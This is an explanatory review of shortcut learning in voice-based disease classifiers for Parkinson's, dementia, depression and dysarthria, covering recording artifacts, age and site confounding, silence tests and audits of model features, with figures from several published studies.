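# Shortcut learning in clinical voice AI, and whether audits of a model's internal features can detect it

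## How voice diagnosis models work and what a shortcut is

Clinical voice AI is software that uses a recording of a person's speech to estimate whether they have a disease. Researchers have built such models for Parkinson's disease, dementia, depression and other conditions, and many report accuracies above 90%. Recordings are appealing because they are cheap and need no needle or scanner, and because patients can make them at home on a phone.

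Besides signs of illness, a voice recording carries information about the microphone, the room and the speaker's age, and sometimes includes the interviewer's voice. If one of these differs between the patients and the healthy volunteers in a dataset, a model can use that difference to tell the groups apart and learn little about the disease. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Such a model scores well in the study that produced it but can fail in a clinic where the difference is absent.

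### Why disease changes speech

*A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides speaking into three stages: forming a thought and wanting to express it (conceptualization), choosing and ordering the words (formulation), and moving breath, vocal folds, tongue and lips to produce them (articulation). Speaking uses more than 100 muscles and several regions of the brain, so an illness can interfere with it at many points.

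Parkinson's disease mostly affects articulation. *Analysis of Voice, Speech, and Language Biomarkers of Parkinson’s Disease* describes how it disrupts control of the muscles of the larynx, and how the vocal folds often close weakly or incompletely. The voice becomes monotonous and rough. Engineers measure the roughness by jitter, the variation in timing from one vocal fold pulse to the next, and shimmer, the variation in strength. The review *Vocal Feature Changes for Monitoring Parkinson’s Disease Progression* reports that both are higher in patients than in healthy speakers, while the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the tonal part of the voice with the noisy part, is lower. Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, affects an earlier stage of speech production. People search for words, use vaguer ones, and make more grammatical mistakes. People with depression tend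 to say less, in a flatter voice, and the length of their pauses and their speaking rate correlate with the severity of the illness.

These vocal signs of disease are real, but few are specific to one disease, or even to disease in general. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* that ageing also raises jitter and shimmer and lowers the harmonics-to-noise ratio. Ng and colleagues describe a comparison of phones, tablets and studio microphones in which shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio differed significantly between devices, though pitch and jitter agreed fairly well. An unusual harmonics-to-noise ratio may therefore reflect Parkinson's disease, old age or the choice of microphone.

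### From recording to score

To build a voice diagnosis model, researchers first record people doing a speaking task. Studies of Parkinson's disease can use a task that strains the vocal folds, such as holding a vowel for as long as possible. Describing a picture suits dementia because it tests word-finding, while depression researchers mostly record interviews. Each recording is then labelled using either a clinician's diagnosis or a cut-off score on a questionnaire. These labels are unreliable, and Ng and colleagues cite evidence that nearly half of Parkinson's diagnoses made in the first five years of the disease are wrong.

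Software then turns the sound into numbers in one of three ways. The most direct is a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Shukla and colleagues used spectrograms with the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. They started with spectrograms of 60 frequency bands, cropped or padded each to 1,024 time steps, and stretched it to 128 bands. They then gave the result to an audio spectrogram transformer, a network with 86.4 million parameters that treats the spectrogram as an image.

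Hand-designed acoustic features are older than learned ones and easier to interpret. The openSMILE toolkit computes standard sets of them, including eGeMAPS, which has 88 features such as measures of pitch, loudness and jitter, and ComParE, which has 6,373.

The third route runs the audio through a speech foundation model, a large network already trained on a great deal of general speech. One such model, wav2vec 2.0, learns from unlabelled audio by identifying the correct content of stretches masked during training. It turns a recording into a sequence of long vectors, often called embeddings. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, can supply both vectors and words. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) used it to transcribe two collections of depression interviews. The vectors from foundation models are powerful but opaque, because nobody can interpret a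 single coordinate the way a neurologist can interpret high jitter as a sign of how the vocal folds are working.

A classifier, which can be very simple, maps the numbers to a diagnosis. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) averaged the wav2vec 2.0 vectors over time and fed the result to a single linear layer. This layer multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, and often the foundation model as well, until the scores fit the labels.

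Since most people make several recordings, the next step is to combine the recordings' scores into one score per person. Shukla and colleagues averaged the scores of 2,131 recordings from eight tasks to get one score for each of 253 people. A threshold then turns each person's score into a yes or a no.

Accuracy depends on where that threshold sits, so researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1.0 means that every patient scores above every control.

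### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. A confounder is a variable, such as age or site, that is linked to both the diagnosis and how the recording sounds. For example, age makes voices rougher, and a model can use that roughness as a shortcut.

Little (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Causal Analyses or Interventional Trials Are Required*, defines a confounder more strictly, as a common cause of the disease status and the recording, and gives age, recording environment and individual identity as examples. Age fits this definition well, but recording environment fits it less well because it does not cause Parkinson's disease. Recording environment is usually associated with disease status because of someone's decision about whom to record where.

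The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. For example, Parkinson's disease is more common in old age, and a study that recruits young volunteers as controls exaggerates that link. If patients and controls are recorded with different microphones, the link between microphone and diagnosis exists only in the dataset.

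A model can learn a shortcut even when real signs of disease are present, because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model produces them. The survey reports that models tend to rely on whichever cue is simpler or less noisy, and shortcuts are often both. Microphone hiss, for example, is present throughout a recording, while a patient hesitates over words only occasionally. Clinical datasets are also small, and those in dementia research often contain only tens to hundreds of minutes of speech. Ng and colleagues looked at 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and found that reported accuracy fell as datasets got larger, although more data should improve it. They attribute this to leakage between training and test data, flexible analysis and selective publication, so the pattern is not direct evidence of shortcuts, but it does suggest that high scores from small datasets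 are unreliable.

### The kinds of shortcut

Recording artifacts are traces that the microphone, the room, file processing or the recording procedure leaves in the audio. A model can sometimes predict the diagnosis accurately from these traces alone. On the Pitt corpus, a standard dataset for Alzheimer's disease, Liu and colleagues reached 98.9% accuracy using only the silent parts of the recordings.

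A demographic proxy is a vocal cue to age, sex, accent or language that a model uses in place of signs of disease. In the Bridge2AI data, patients with Parkinson's disease were on average 27.5 years older than the controls, and a classifier given only age did as well as the voice model.

Recruiting patients and controls through different routes creates shortcuts. The Bridge2AI Parkinson's group includes 62 Canadian patients and no Canadian controls, so anything in the audio that identifies a Canadian site also identifies a Parkinson's patient in this data. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening from cough sounds, advises researchers to treat device, site, recruitment pathway and recording protocol as potential confounders from the start.

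Speaker identity becomes a shortcut when recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data. A person's diagnosis is normally the same in every recording, so a model can get it right by recognizing the voice. The risk is large in some Parkinson's datasets, which contain six or seven recordings of each participant, or about 140 in one case (*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, 2026). In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for depression. One model was 97.65% accurate when the test speakers also appeared in its training data and 58.74% accurate when they did not. This is the easiest shortcut to prevent, because it only requires splitting the data by person.

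When researchers pool several small datasets, knowing which dataset a speaker came from can help predict the diagnosis. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, combined five corpora in which the share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52%. Scoring each speaker by the share in their corpus, without using any audio, would give an AUC of 0.697. The corpora differed in language, equipment, recruitment and labelling, and Polak and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences with five corpora.

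The interviewer's behavior can also provide a shortcut, though a subtler one. In DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of depression interviews, a human operator speaks through an animated interviewer called Ellie by choosing from 191 set prompts. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) found that a model given only Ellie's side of the transcript did slightly better than one given only the participant's. It relied mostly on a few questions about past mental health care, such as whether the person still goes to therapy. When a participant reports a diagnosis, the operator asks follow-up questions, which reveal the participant's answer. These prompts do carry information about depression, but it comes from the patient's history and the operator's reaction to it, and a tool meant to detect depression from speech cannot rely on having either.

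Finally, the set of tasks a patient completed can act as a cue. Shukla and colleagues got an AUC of 0.843 for Parkinson's disease with their eight selected tasks and 0.942 with every available task. They suspect that older or sicker participants skip certain tasks, so the pattern of missing recordings affects the averaged score. Their explanation is plausible but not settled, because the second model also had more than four times as many recordings to learn from.

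### A worked example with two devices

Suppose a study has 100 patients and 100 controls. The team records 90 patients and 10 controls on device A, and the other 10 patients and 90 controls on device B. Suppose also that a model responds only to the device, giving everyone recorded on A a score of 1 and everyone recorded on B a score of 0.

It labels 90 patients and 90 controls correctly, an accuracy of 90%. For the AUC, compare each patient with each control, which makes 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them the patient is on A and the control on B, so the patient scores higher. In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs the order is reversed. The remaining 1,800 pairs share a device and tie. Hence

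AUC = (8,100 + ½ × 1,800) / 10,000 = 0.90.

Polak and colleagues give the same calculation for any number of groups. Group k contains P_k patients and N_k controls, and everyone's score is the share of patients in their group. The AUC is a sum divided by the total number of patients times the total number of controls. The sum includes P_j × N_k for each ordered pair of groups (j, k) in which j has the higher share of patients, and half of P_j × N_k for each ordered pair with equal shares, including each group paired with itself.

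Now suppose a clinic that owns only device A buys the model. Every visitor gets a score of 1, so every pair of ill and healthy visitors ties and the AUC is 0.5. Because the model classifies every visitor as ill, its accuracy is 50% if half of them are ill and 5% if 5 in 100 are.

The usual safeguard, a held-out test, would not reveal this problem. In such a test, the team sets aside some participants, say 20 patients and 20 controls, and keeps them out of training. But a random draw of 20 patients will contain about 18 on device A, and a random draw of 20 controls about 2, so the model scores 90% again. Repeating the split many times does not help, and neither does keeping all of a speaker's recordings on the same side of it. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would make things worse in one respect, because it would narrow the margin of error around a misleading score. Ng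 and colleagues point out that training, validation and test sets cut from one dataset share hardware, firmware and background noise. Little says outright that cross-validation, which rotates the part of a dataset used for testing, cannot correct for confounding.

If the device was recorded, the one way to detect this shortcut within the dataset is to score the model only among people recorded on device A. Its AUC in that group is 0.5, no better than chance, which shows that it was relying on the device. Often this check is impossible because nobody recorded the relevant fact, or because no single device, site or country includes both patients and controls. Bridge2AI's current release does not identify sites, and it has no Canadian controls, so patients and controls can't be compared within Canada.

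### Information a model encodes and information it uses

A voice model encodes a piece of information if someone can read it off the model's internal activations. It uses the information if changing it would change the diagnosis. An investigator who can identify the recording device almost perfectly from the activations has shown that the model encodes the device, but not yet that it uses the device as a shortcut.

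Two models can use the same wav2vec 2.0 vectors, which include information about the recording device, and differ only in the final layer. One model's final layer relies on the timing of speech and gives the device no weight, while the other's relies on the device. A probe is a simple classifier that an investigator trains on a model's activations to see what they contain. Applied to the shared vectors, it returns the same result for both models, but only the model that relies on the device becomes much less accurate at the clinic with device A.

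Foundation models encode a lot of this kind of information. Polak and colleagues identified a speaker's corpus from six kinds of speech representation with 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy. They add that how much a classifier uses corpus membership depends on the representation and the learning procedure. Medical imaging has the same pattern. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats broadly encoded attributes such as sex and race as available shortcuts, which models may come to rely on when the training data links them to the label.

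Yeh and colleagues retrained their depression model with a penalty for encoding speaker identity. Its accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 90.95% to 67.25%, but its accuracy at detecting depression in speakers from its training data fell only from 97.65% to 94.78%. A model trained with the same penalty reached just 62.36% on speakers who were not in its training data, so the high accuracy on familiar speakers still depended mostly on having trained on their voices.

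To test whether a model uses an internal feature, an investigator has to change that feature. In ablation, the investigator removes or zeroes the feature and checks whether the prediction changes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a related method called ShorT, which alters how a medical model encodes an attribute such as age and measures the effect on performance and fairness. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) observe in *All I Hear is Noise?* that Parkinson's disease and the distance between mouth and microphone both change loudness. If ablation shows that a model depends on loudness, the investigator still has to work out which of the two the model learned.

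Developers can check a voice model in three ways before it reaches patients. An internal feature audit uses probes, ablation or sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a few active entries from a learned dictionary) to examine the model's activations and find out what its predictions depend on. External validation tests the finished model on data from places or populations absent from its training data. Controlled data has a weaker link between diagnosis and confounder, because patients are matched with similar controls or both groups are recorded on the same equipment. It is not yet known how much an audit adds for a team that already has external validation and controlled data.

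## Tests on silence and other sound without the patient's speech

Researchers can look for recording artifacts directly by removing the patient's speech and trying to predict the diagnosis from what remains. In a silence test, they train and test a classifier only on the parts of recordings without speech. If patients and controls were recorded in the same room with the same microphone, and silence contains no sign of the disease, the classifier should do no better than chance.

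Researchers locate the speech using timestamps in a manual transcript or a voice activity detector, a program that estimates how likely it is that someone is speaking at each moment. They delete the speech, often join the remaining pieces end to end, and train a new classifier on the result. They then compare its score with the score for full recordings and with the score expected by chance. The chance score depends on the share of patients in the data and on the measure, so it is not always 50%, and several published scores look less impressive when compared with the correct chance score.

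### Silence in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt recordings date from the 1980s. In the part most researchers use, people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a kitchen scene. Liu and colleagues used the transcripts' timestamps to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence in recordings of 168 patients and 99 controls. They used one recording per person, joined its silent stretches and kept the first 35 seconds. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

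The model was 98.9% accurate on silence, 97.2% on full recordings and 90.3% on the participants' speech alone. Answering "Alzheimer's" every time would have scored about 63%, roughly the share of patients. Standard classifiers given the ComParE features of the same silence scored between 80.1% and 87.6%, so the result does not depend on a large network.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Mandarin recordings of the same picture task from a Shanghai hospital. Accuracy was 81% on full recordings and about chance (57.3%) on silence, although only 65 recordings had enough silence to use. Silence is therefore not informative in every Alzheimer's dataset.

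Liu and colleagues also tested two benchmarks drawn from Pitt. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, ADReSS, and ADReSSo is its larger successor. Both are balanced for age and gender and use processed audio. On silence, they got 56.7% for ADReSS and 61.3% for ADReSSo, where chance is close to 50%. Luck could easily produce the ADReSS result, which comes from 150 recordings, but it is a poor explanation for the ADReSSo result, which comes from 235.

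Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2024) tested ADReSSo more thoroughly in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, running each classifier with 50 different random splits of the data. The highest mean AUC on non-speech was 0.66, so ADReSSo also contains a weak cue, though the balanced subsets are far less affected than raw Pitt.

It is unclear what made them cleaner. Balancing age and gender doesn't directly remove differences in microphones or rooms, so noise removal is the obvious candidate. When Liu and colleagues removed steady noise from the full Pitt recordings and evened out their volume, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%, which is chance, and accuracy on full recordings fell from 97.2% to 82%. But when Gauder and colleagues tested the unprocessed ADReSSo recordings, non-speech scores were already close to chance. The organizers may have happened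 to select recordings with less of the artifact. The difference may also come from the methods, since Liu and colleagues retrained the speech model itself, while Gauder and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a small network on its output. Running Liu and colleagues' method on the unprocessed ADReSSo recordings would help decide between these explanations.

Gauder and colleagues did find one likely cause of the remaining cue. The original files are MP3s, and 16 of the 77 controls have a constant bit rate, while every patient's file has a variable one. A model that detected only this difference would rank all patients above those 16 controls and tie them with the other 61, for an AUC of

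(16 + ½ × 61) / 77 = 0.60.

The bit rate could thus account for much of the 0.66, but not all of it. Even this partial explanation is uncertain, because the most reliable trace of the bit rate was at 14 to 16 kHz, and the researchers had discarded everything above 8 kHz before training. A model would have had to detect the bit rate from some other trace.

Their second dataset, of 39 Spanish speakers in Chile, had a more obvious problem. Sixteen of the 21 patients but only 2 of the 18 controls had recordings at the lowest sampling rate, and 10 controls but no patients had files in the compressed AAC format. Gauder and colleagues converted everything to the lowest sampling rate and still got a mean AUC of up to 0.75 from non-speech. The results were similar whether annotators marked the speech by hand or an automatic detector did, so speech that the detector missed is unlikely to explain them.

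### Noisier recordings of people with dysarthria

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which a neurological condition weakens or disrupts control of the speech muscles. Researchers often test dysarthria classifiers on UA-Speech and TORGO, two corpora made for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions are useful.

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the speech with the strength of the background sound. In UA-Speech, the ratio averaged 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for patients. In TORGO, it averaged 2.1 for controls and −4.0 for patients. The ratio would also be lower if patients spoke more quietly, so the gap does not prove that the rooms or equipment differed.

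They then trained seven kinds of classifier on speech only, on non-speech only, and on both, each time testing on a speaker left out of training. On UA-Speech, all seven did better on non-speech than on speech. One that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the sound spectrum, was 81.0% accurate on speech and 100% accurate on non-speech. On TORGO, five of the seven were 20 to 29 percentage points more accurate on non-speech than on speech. The other two, both based on wav2vec 2.0, were at most 60% accurate on either input.

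The comparison rests on very small corpora, with 28 speakers in UA-Speech and 14 in the TORGO selection, so each TORGO speaker accounts for 7 percentage points. The non-speech classifiers also had more audio to learn from, since UA-Speech contains on average 1,323 seconds of non-speech and 564 seconds of speech per speaker. Neither weakness explains how a classifier could identify every dysarthric speaker in UA-Speech without any speech.

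### The interviewer's voice and words

Researchers can also remove the patient's speech and keep the interviewer's. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the speech of Pitt participants and tested it on the speech of their interviewers, labeling each interviewer clip with the participant's diagnosis. Accuracy was 83.1% on the Pitt data and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the interviewer clips came from sessions left out of training. If they did not, the model could have reached 83.1% partly by recognizing background noise from sessions it was trained on.

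Burdisso and colleagues tested depression detection on transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ interviews instead of audio. They report F1 averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of people a model assigns to a group who belong there) and recall (the share of the group's members it finds). A graph-based text model scored 0.85 on participants' answers and 0.88 on the prompts of Ellie, the animated interviewer. When both versions had to agree before calling someone depressed, the score was 0.90, the highest at the time for any text-only method on this dataset. A transformer model scored 0.72 on answers and 0.84 on prompts. It still scored 0.84 when given only prompts from the second half of the interviews, where Ellie asks about past mental health care, but 0.60 when given only those from the first half.

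The evaluation set had 35 interviews, so a single interview can move the graph model's score from 0.85 to 0.88. Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison and added the official test set of 47 interviews, which had not been used to choose the models' settings. The graph model's score fell to 0.62 on prompts and 0.59 on answers. The transformer scored lower on prompts than on answers, 0.53 against 0.68. The prompts do contain a cue, but the evidence that models score higher on them than on the patient's own words in DAIC-WOZ comes from a very small sample.

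The effect is much larger in ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus of 116 people. The transformer scored 0.98 on the interviewer's words and 0.79 on the participant's, even though the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. Whisper produced these transcripts, and some of the "interviewer" text may be an artifact. Watawana and colleagues also used Whisper to transcribe another corpus, and one excerpt from it includes "Thanks for watching!", a phrase Whisper tends to produce from near-silent audio.

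A silence test would not find a shortcut in the interviewer's wording. Developers have to remove the interviewer from the training data to avoid that shortcut.

### Five corpora in one design

Jouaiti and Ma ran the broadest comparison, using an extended version of DAIC-WOZ (depression, 275 people), TORGO (dysarthria, 15 people), Neurovoz (Parkinson's disease, 112 people), MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease, 37 people) and UCLASS (stuttering, 128 people). UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so for that dataset they predicted whether a recording came from a clinic or from University College London.

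For each corpus, they trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on the first second of each recording, on the full recording, and on the non-speech segments joined together. They did this with three sets of features, using both raw and noise-reduced audio. They trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the groups' F1 scores weighted by group size. Each cell below gives the scores for the first second, the full recording and the non-speech segments, in that order.

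| Corpus | Audio | ComParE | eGeMAPS | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | raw | 0.87 / 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.87 / 0.90 |
| TORGO | denoised | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.71 |
| DAIC | raw | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.74 |
| DAIC | denoised | 0.61 / 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| UCLASS (site) | raw | 0.60 / 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
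| UCLASS (site) | denoised | 0.67 / 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | raw | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.46 |
| MDVR-KCL | denoised | 0.54 / 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.74 / 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | raw | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Neurovoz | denoised | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.71 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.74 / 0.62 |

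According to the abstract, "silence-only classification frequently matched or exceeded full-audio performance" across all datasets, but the table supports this for only some corpora. With raw audio, silence equals or beats the full recording in 8 of 15 comparisons: all three for TORGO, all three for UCLASS and two for DAIC. It never does so for the two Parkinson's corpora, Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL. In Neurovoz, silence comes within 0.01 of full audio in two comparisons, but in MDVR-KCL it does far worse with every feature set, scoring 0.46 against 0.74 with wav2vec 2.0. With denoised audio, silence equals or beats the full recording in only 3 of 15 comparisons.

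The DAIC scores also need a different baseline. Of the 275 participants, 209, or 76%, were not depressed. Suppose a classifier calls everyone "not depressed", and let p be the share for whom that is correct. Its precision for that group is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 there is 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 for the depressed group is 0. The weighted average is therefore

p × 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.76² / 1.76 ≈ 0.66.

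Half of the 18 DAIC scores are at or below the baseline of 0.67, so they are not evidence that the classifier found anything in the audio. The raw wav2vec 2.0 scores of 0.74 are somewhat better. Oddly, with raw audio, each of the three feature sets scores the same on the first second as on the full interview. The paper takes this as evidence of a recording cue, but a processing error is worth ruling out.

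The most striking results come from TORGO, which also has the smallest test set, at three people (a fifth of its 15 speakers). Each person made many recordings, but these share a voice and a recording setup, so they are not independent evidence, and the score of 0.90 could be quite different with another three people. The MDVR-KCL test set has about seven people, which may be why denoised silence scores 0.87 with one feature set and 0.54 with another. Jouaiti and Ma used one split per corpus and report no margins of error. But Schu and colleagues reached a similar result on TORGO while testing on every speaker in turn, and that agreement is more convincing than either set of numbers alone.

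In UCLASS, silence identified the recording site with an F1 of up to 0.89. The Neurovoz protocol reports the same equipment and environment for everyone, but silence still scores 0.65 to 0.71 on raw audio, with about 22 people in the test set. That could reflect an artifact the protocol missed, sounds related to Parkinson's disease, or chance.

### Denoising as a remedy

Removing background noise makes it harder to detect the diagnosis from non-speech audio in some datasets but not in others. It worked for Liu and colleagues on Pitt. In TORGO, denoising lowered the silence scores from 0.82–0.90 to 0.71–0.74, while the full-audio scores rose. Gauder and colleagues found that noise reduction did not consistently help. On ADReSSo, it raised the non-speech AUC of the wav2vec 2.0 classifier. In the Spanish data, noise reduction alone did not help, but evening out the loudness first brought the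 score closer to chance.

One reason is that noise-reduction software leaves traces of its own that depend on the noise it removed. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) showed this with acted emotional speech in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*. They gave each of four emotions its own background noise, such as a kitchen or a park, and cleaned the recordings with one of two enhancement models. A classifier trained and tested on the original clean speech was 59.3% accurate. Classifiers trained and tested on the cleaned-up recordings reached 75.4% to 85.4% when the same enhancement model had processed both the training and test recordings. Speech alone could not support such scores, so the classifiers must have used traces of the noise or of its removal. The data are not clinical, but the same mechanism can operate when the labels are diagnoses.

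Low scores on silence after denoising are less reassuring than they seem, because the denoising software may have removed the cue from the silent parts but left a related distortion in the speech.

### Whether silence carries signs of disease

One objection to the silence test is that a classifier can detect the disease itself from parts of a recording without speech. People with dementia pause to search for words, and *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) lists more frequent pauses among its candidate signs of cognitive impairment. A person with a movement disorder may breathe audibly.

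Liu and colleagues removed some of this information by joining the silent stretches and not giving the model their individual lengths. Some information about length may remain, because each join leaves an abrupt change in the sound, and 35 seconds built from short pauses contains more joins than 35 seconds built from long ones. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, processed each stretch separately for this reason. What counts as silence also depends on the speech detector. Jouaiti and Ma counted sound as speech only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.8, while Gauder and colleagues used 0.5. The stricter setting puts more faint or unclear speech into the "silence", and unclear speech is a symptom of dysarthria.

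The objection fails for Pitt. Removing steady background noise does not change how long people pause and should leave many audible breaths, yet it reduced accuracy on silence from 98.9% to chance. Silence was uninformative for the Mandarin patients, even though they had the same disease and did the same task. It would also be strange for pauses to identify Alzheimer's disease better than the speech around them.

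In the dysarthria corpora, it is harder to rule out that the non-speech audio contains symptoms. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech* (2019) reports that in UA-Speech the silence before a word lasts 0.569 seconds on average for highly intelligible dysarthric speakers and 0.532 seconds for healthy ones. This difference is too small to separate the groups, but the comparison covers only the milder cases. Patients' breathing or involuntary sounds could also have contributed to the high non-speech scores, alongside the difference in background noise. When scores are near 0.7, as in Neurovoz, a silence test cannot distinguish a weak symptom from a weak artifact. To distinguish them, researchers would need to record patients and controls in the same room, or record the empty room before each session and test the model on those recordings.

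### From an available cue to one the model uses

When a classifier trained only on silence scores well, the recordings contain a cue to the diagnosis outside the speech. A model trained on full recordings may not use that cue, because it can also learn from the speech. On TORGO, the MFCC classifier of Schu and colleagues scored 88.9% on non-speech and 60.0% on speech, but only 57.8% when trained on both together, so adding the non-speech cue did not improve on its speech score. A neural network in the same study scored 71.1% on speech and 91.1% on both, which suggests that it used the non-speech cue.

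Other experiments show that models often use such a cue when it is available. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls and added a different background noise to each group, for example kitchen noise to one and living-room noise to the other. They then trained models on the full recordings. With speech 100 times as powerful as the noise, a convolutional network was 99.9% accurate on new speakers with the same noises and 54.1% accurate on clean speech. The accuracy of a classifier using wav2vec 2.0 fell less, from 98.1% to 70.3%. When the noise was another 100 times weaker, the network's accuracy still fell from 84.8% to 77.2%, but the wav2vec 2.0 classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Whether a model uses a noise cue therefore depends on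 the strength of the cue and the kind of model.

The evidence from real datasets is less direct. The Pitt model that classified interviewers' voices was trained only on participants' speech, so it must have learned something common to participants' and interviewers' speech, most likely the sound of the recording. Jouaiti and Ma trained models on the first second of each recording and tested them on full recordings of other people. In DAIC, where 84% of those first seconds contain no speech, the score was 0.75, the same as after training on full recordings. In TORGO, it was 0.73, compared with 0.82 after training on full recordings. After a SHAP analysis pointed to loudness, they equalized the volume of the TORGO recordings. This left the silence score at 0.92, so loudness cannot be the only cue.

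A model trained on Pitt evidently learned some signs of the disease as well as the background noise, even though the diagnosis can be predicted from the silence in Pitt's recordings. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on raw Pitt and on several processed versions of it, then tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate collection of 56 picture descriptions. The model trained on raw Pitt did best, with an average F1 of 0.745 over the two groups. If it had learned only Pitt's background noise, it should have scored near chance on Lu, unless Lu shares the artifact.

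Researchers can test what a trained model responds to by changing the sound and keeping the model fixed. Kopar and colleagues added noise or echo to ADReSSo recordings and counted how often a trained classifier's predictions changed. In the most extreme case, using the first layer of a speech model, noise changed 51% of the predictions and echo changed 8%. Background sound can therefore affect predictions even when the patient's speech is present. But noise levels in the original recordings did not differ significantly between patients and controls, so this sensitivity is not evidence that the classifier had learned noise as a shortcut. A model that relied entirely on speech could also fail once noise covered the speech.

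The silence test can also miss a shortcut, because some properties of a room or microphone, such as echo, are audible only when someone speaks. In the ADReSSo training data, a standard measure of echo differed significantly between patients and controls, and Kopar and colleagues could estimate it from recordings that included speech but hardly at all from the silence. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs the test on any speech dataset and flags better-than-chance results, but a result at chance does not rule out a shortcut.

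## Predicting the diagnosis from age and place alone

A silence test cannot detect a model's reliance on the speaker's age, because age is audible in the speech itself. Researchers can check for this by giving a simple classifier only facts such as age, sex or recruitment site, with no audio, and measuring how well it predicts the diagnosis. If this baseline does as well as the voice model, the voice model's score is not by itself evidence that the model detects the disease. The AUC of 0.697 that Polak and colleagues calculated from corpus membership is a baseline of this kind.

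The baseline and the voice model need the same data splits. With a few hundred participants, the result of five-fold cross-validation depends on who is in each fold. In the audit of the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset by Shukla and colleagues, the voice model's AUC for Parkinson's disease had a standard deviation of 0.037 across the five folds, larger than the gap between its AUC and the baseline's. With shared splits, each person gets one score from each classifier, and both classifiers are trained on the same people. Researchers can then test the difference between the two AUCs on the same participants, which cancels out much of the chance variation.

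### Age and country in the Bridge2AI data

Shukla and colleagues selected 106 people with Parkinson's disease and 147 controls from the dataset's 833 participants. The patients were on average 27.5 years older than the controls (72.3 versus 44.8). The groups differed less by sex, with men making up 57% of the patients and 48% of the controls.

The audio spectrogram transformer, first trained on everyone, reached an AUC of 0.843 (95% confidence interval 0.791 to 0.890). A logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a number into a probability, reached 0.875 using age alone. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.36). Sex alone reached 0.543, and adding it to age did not improve the prediction.

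The comparison gave the voice model a slight advantage. Shukla and colleagues stopped its training at the point where it did best on the held-out fold, then reported its results on that same fold, which inflates its score but not the age baseline's.

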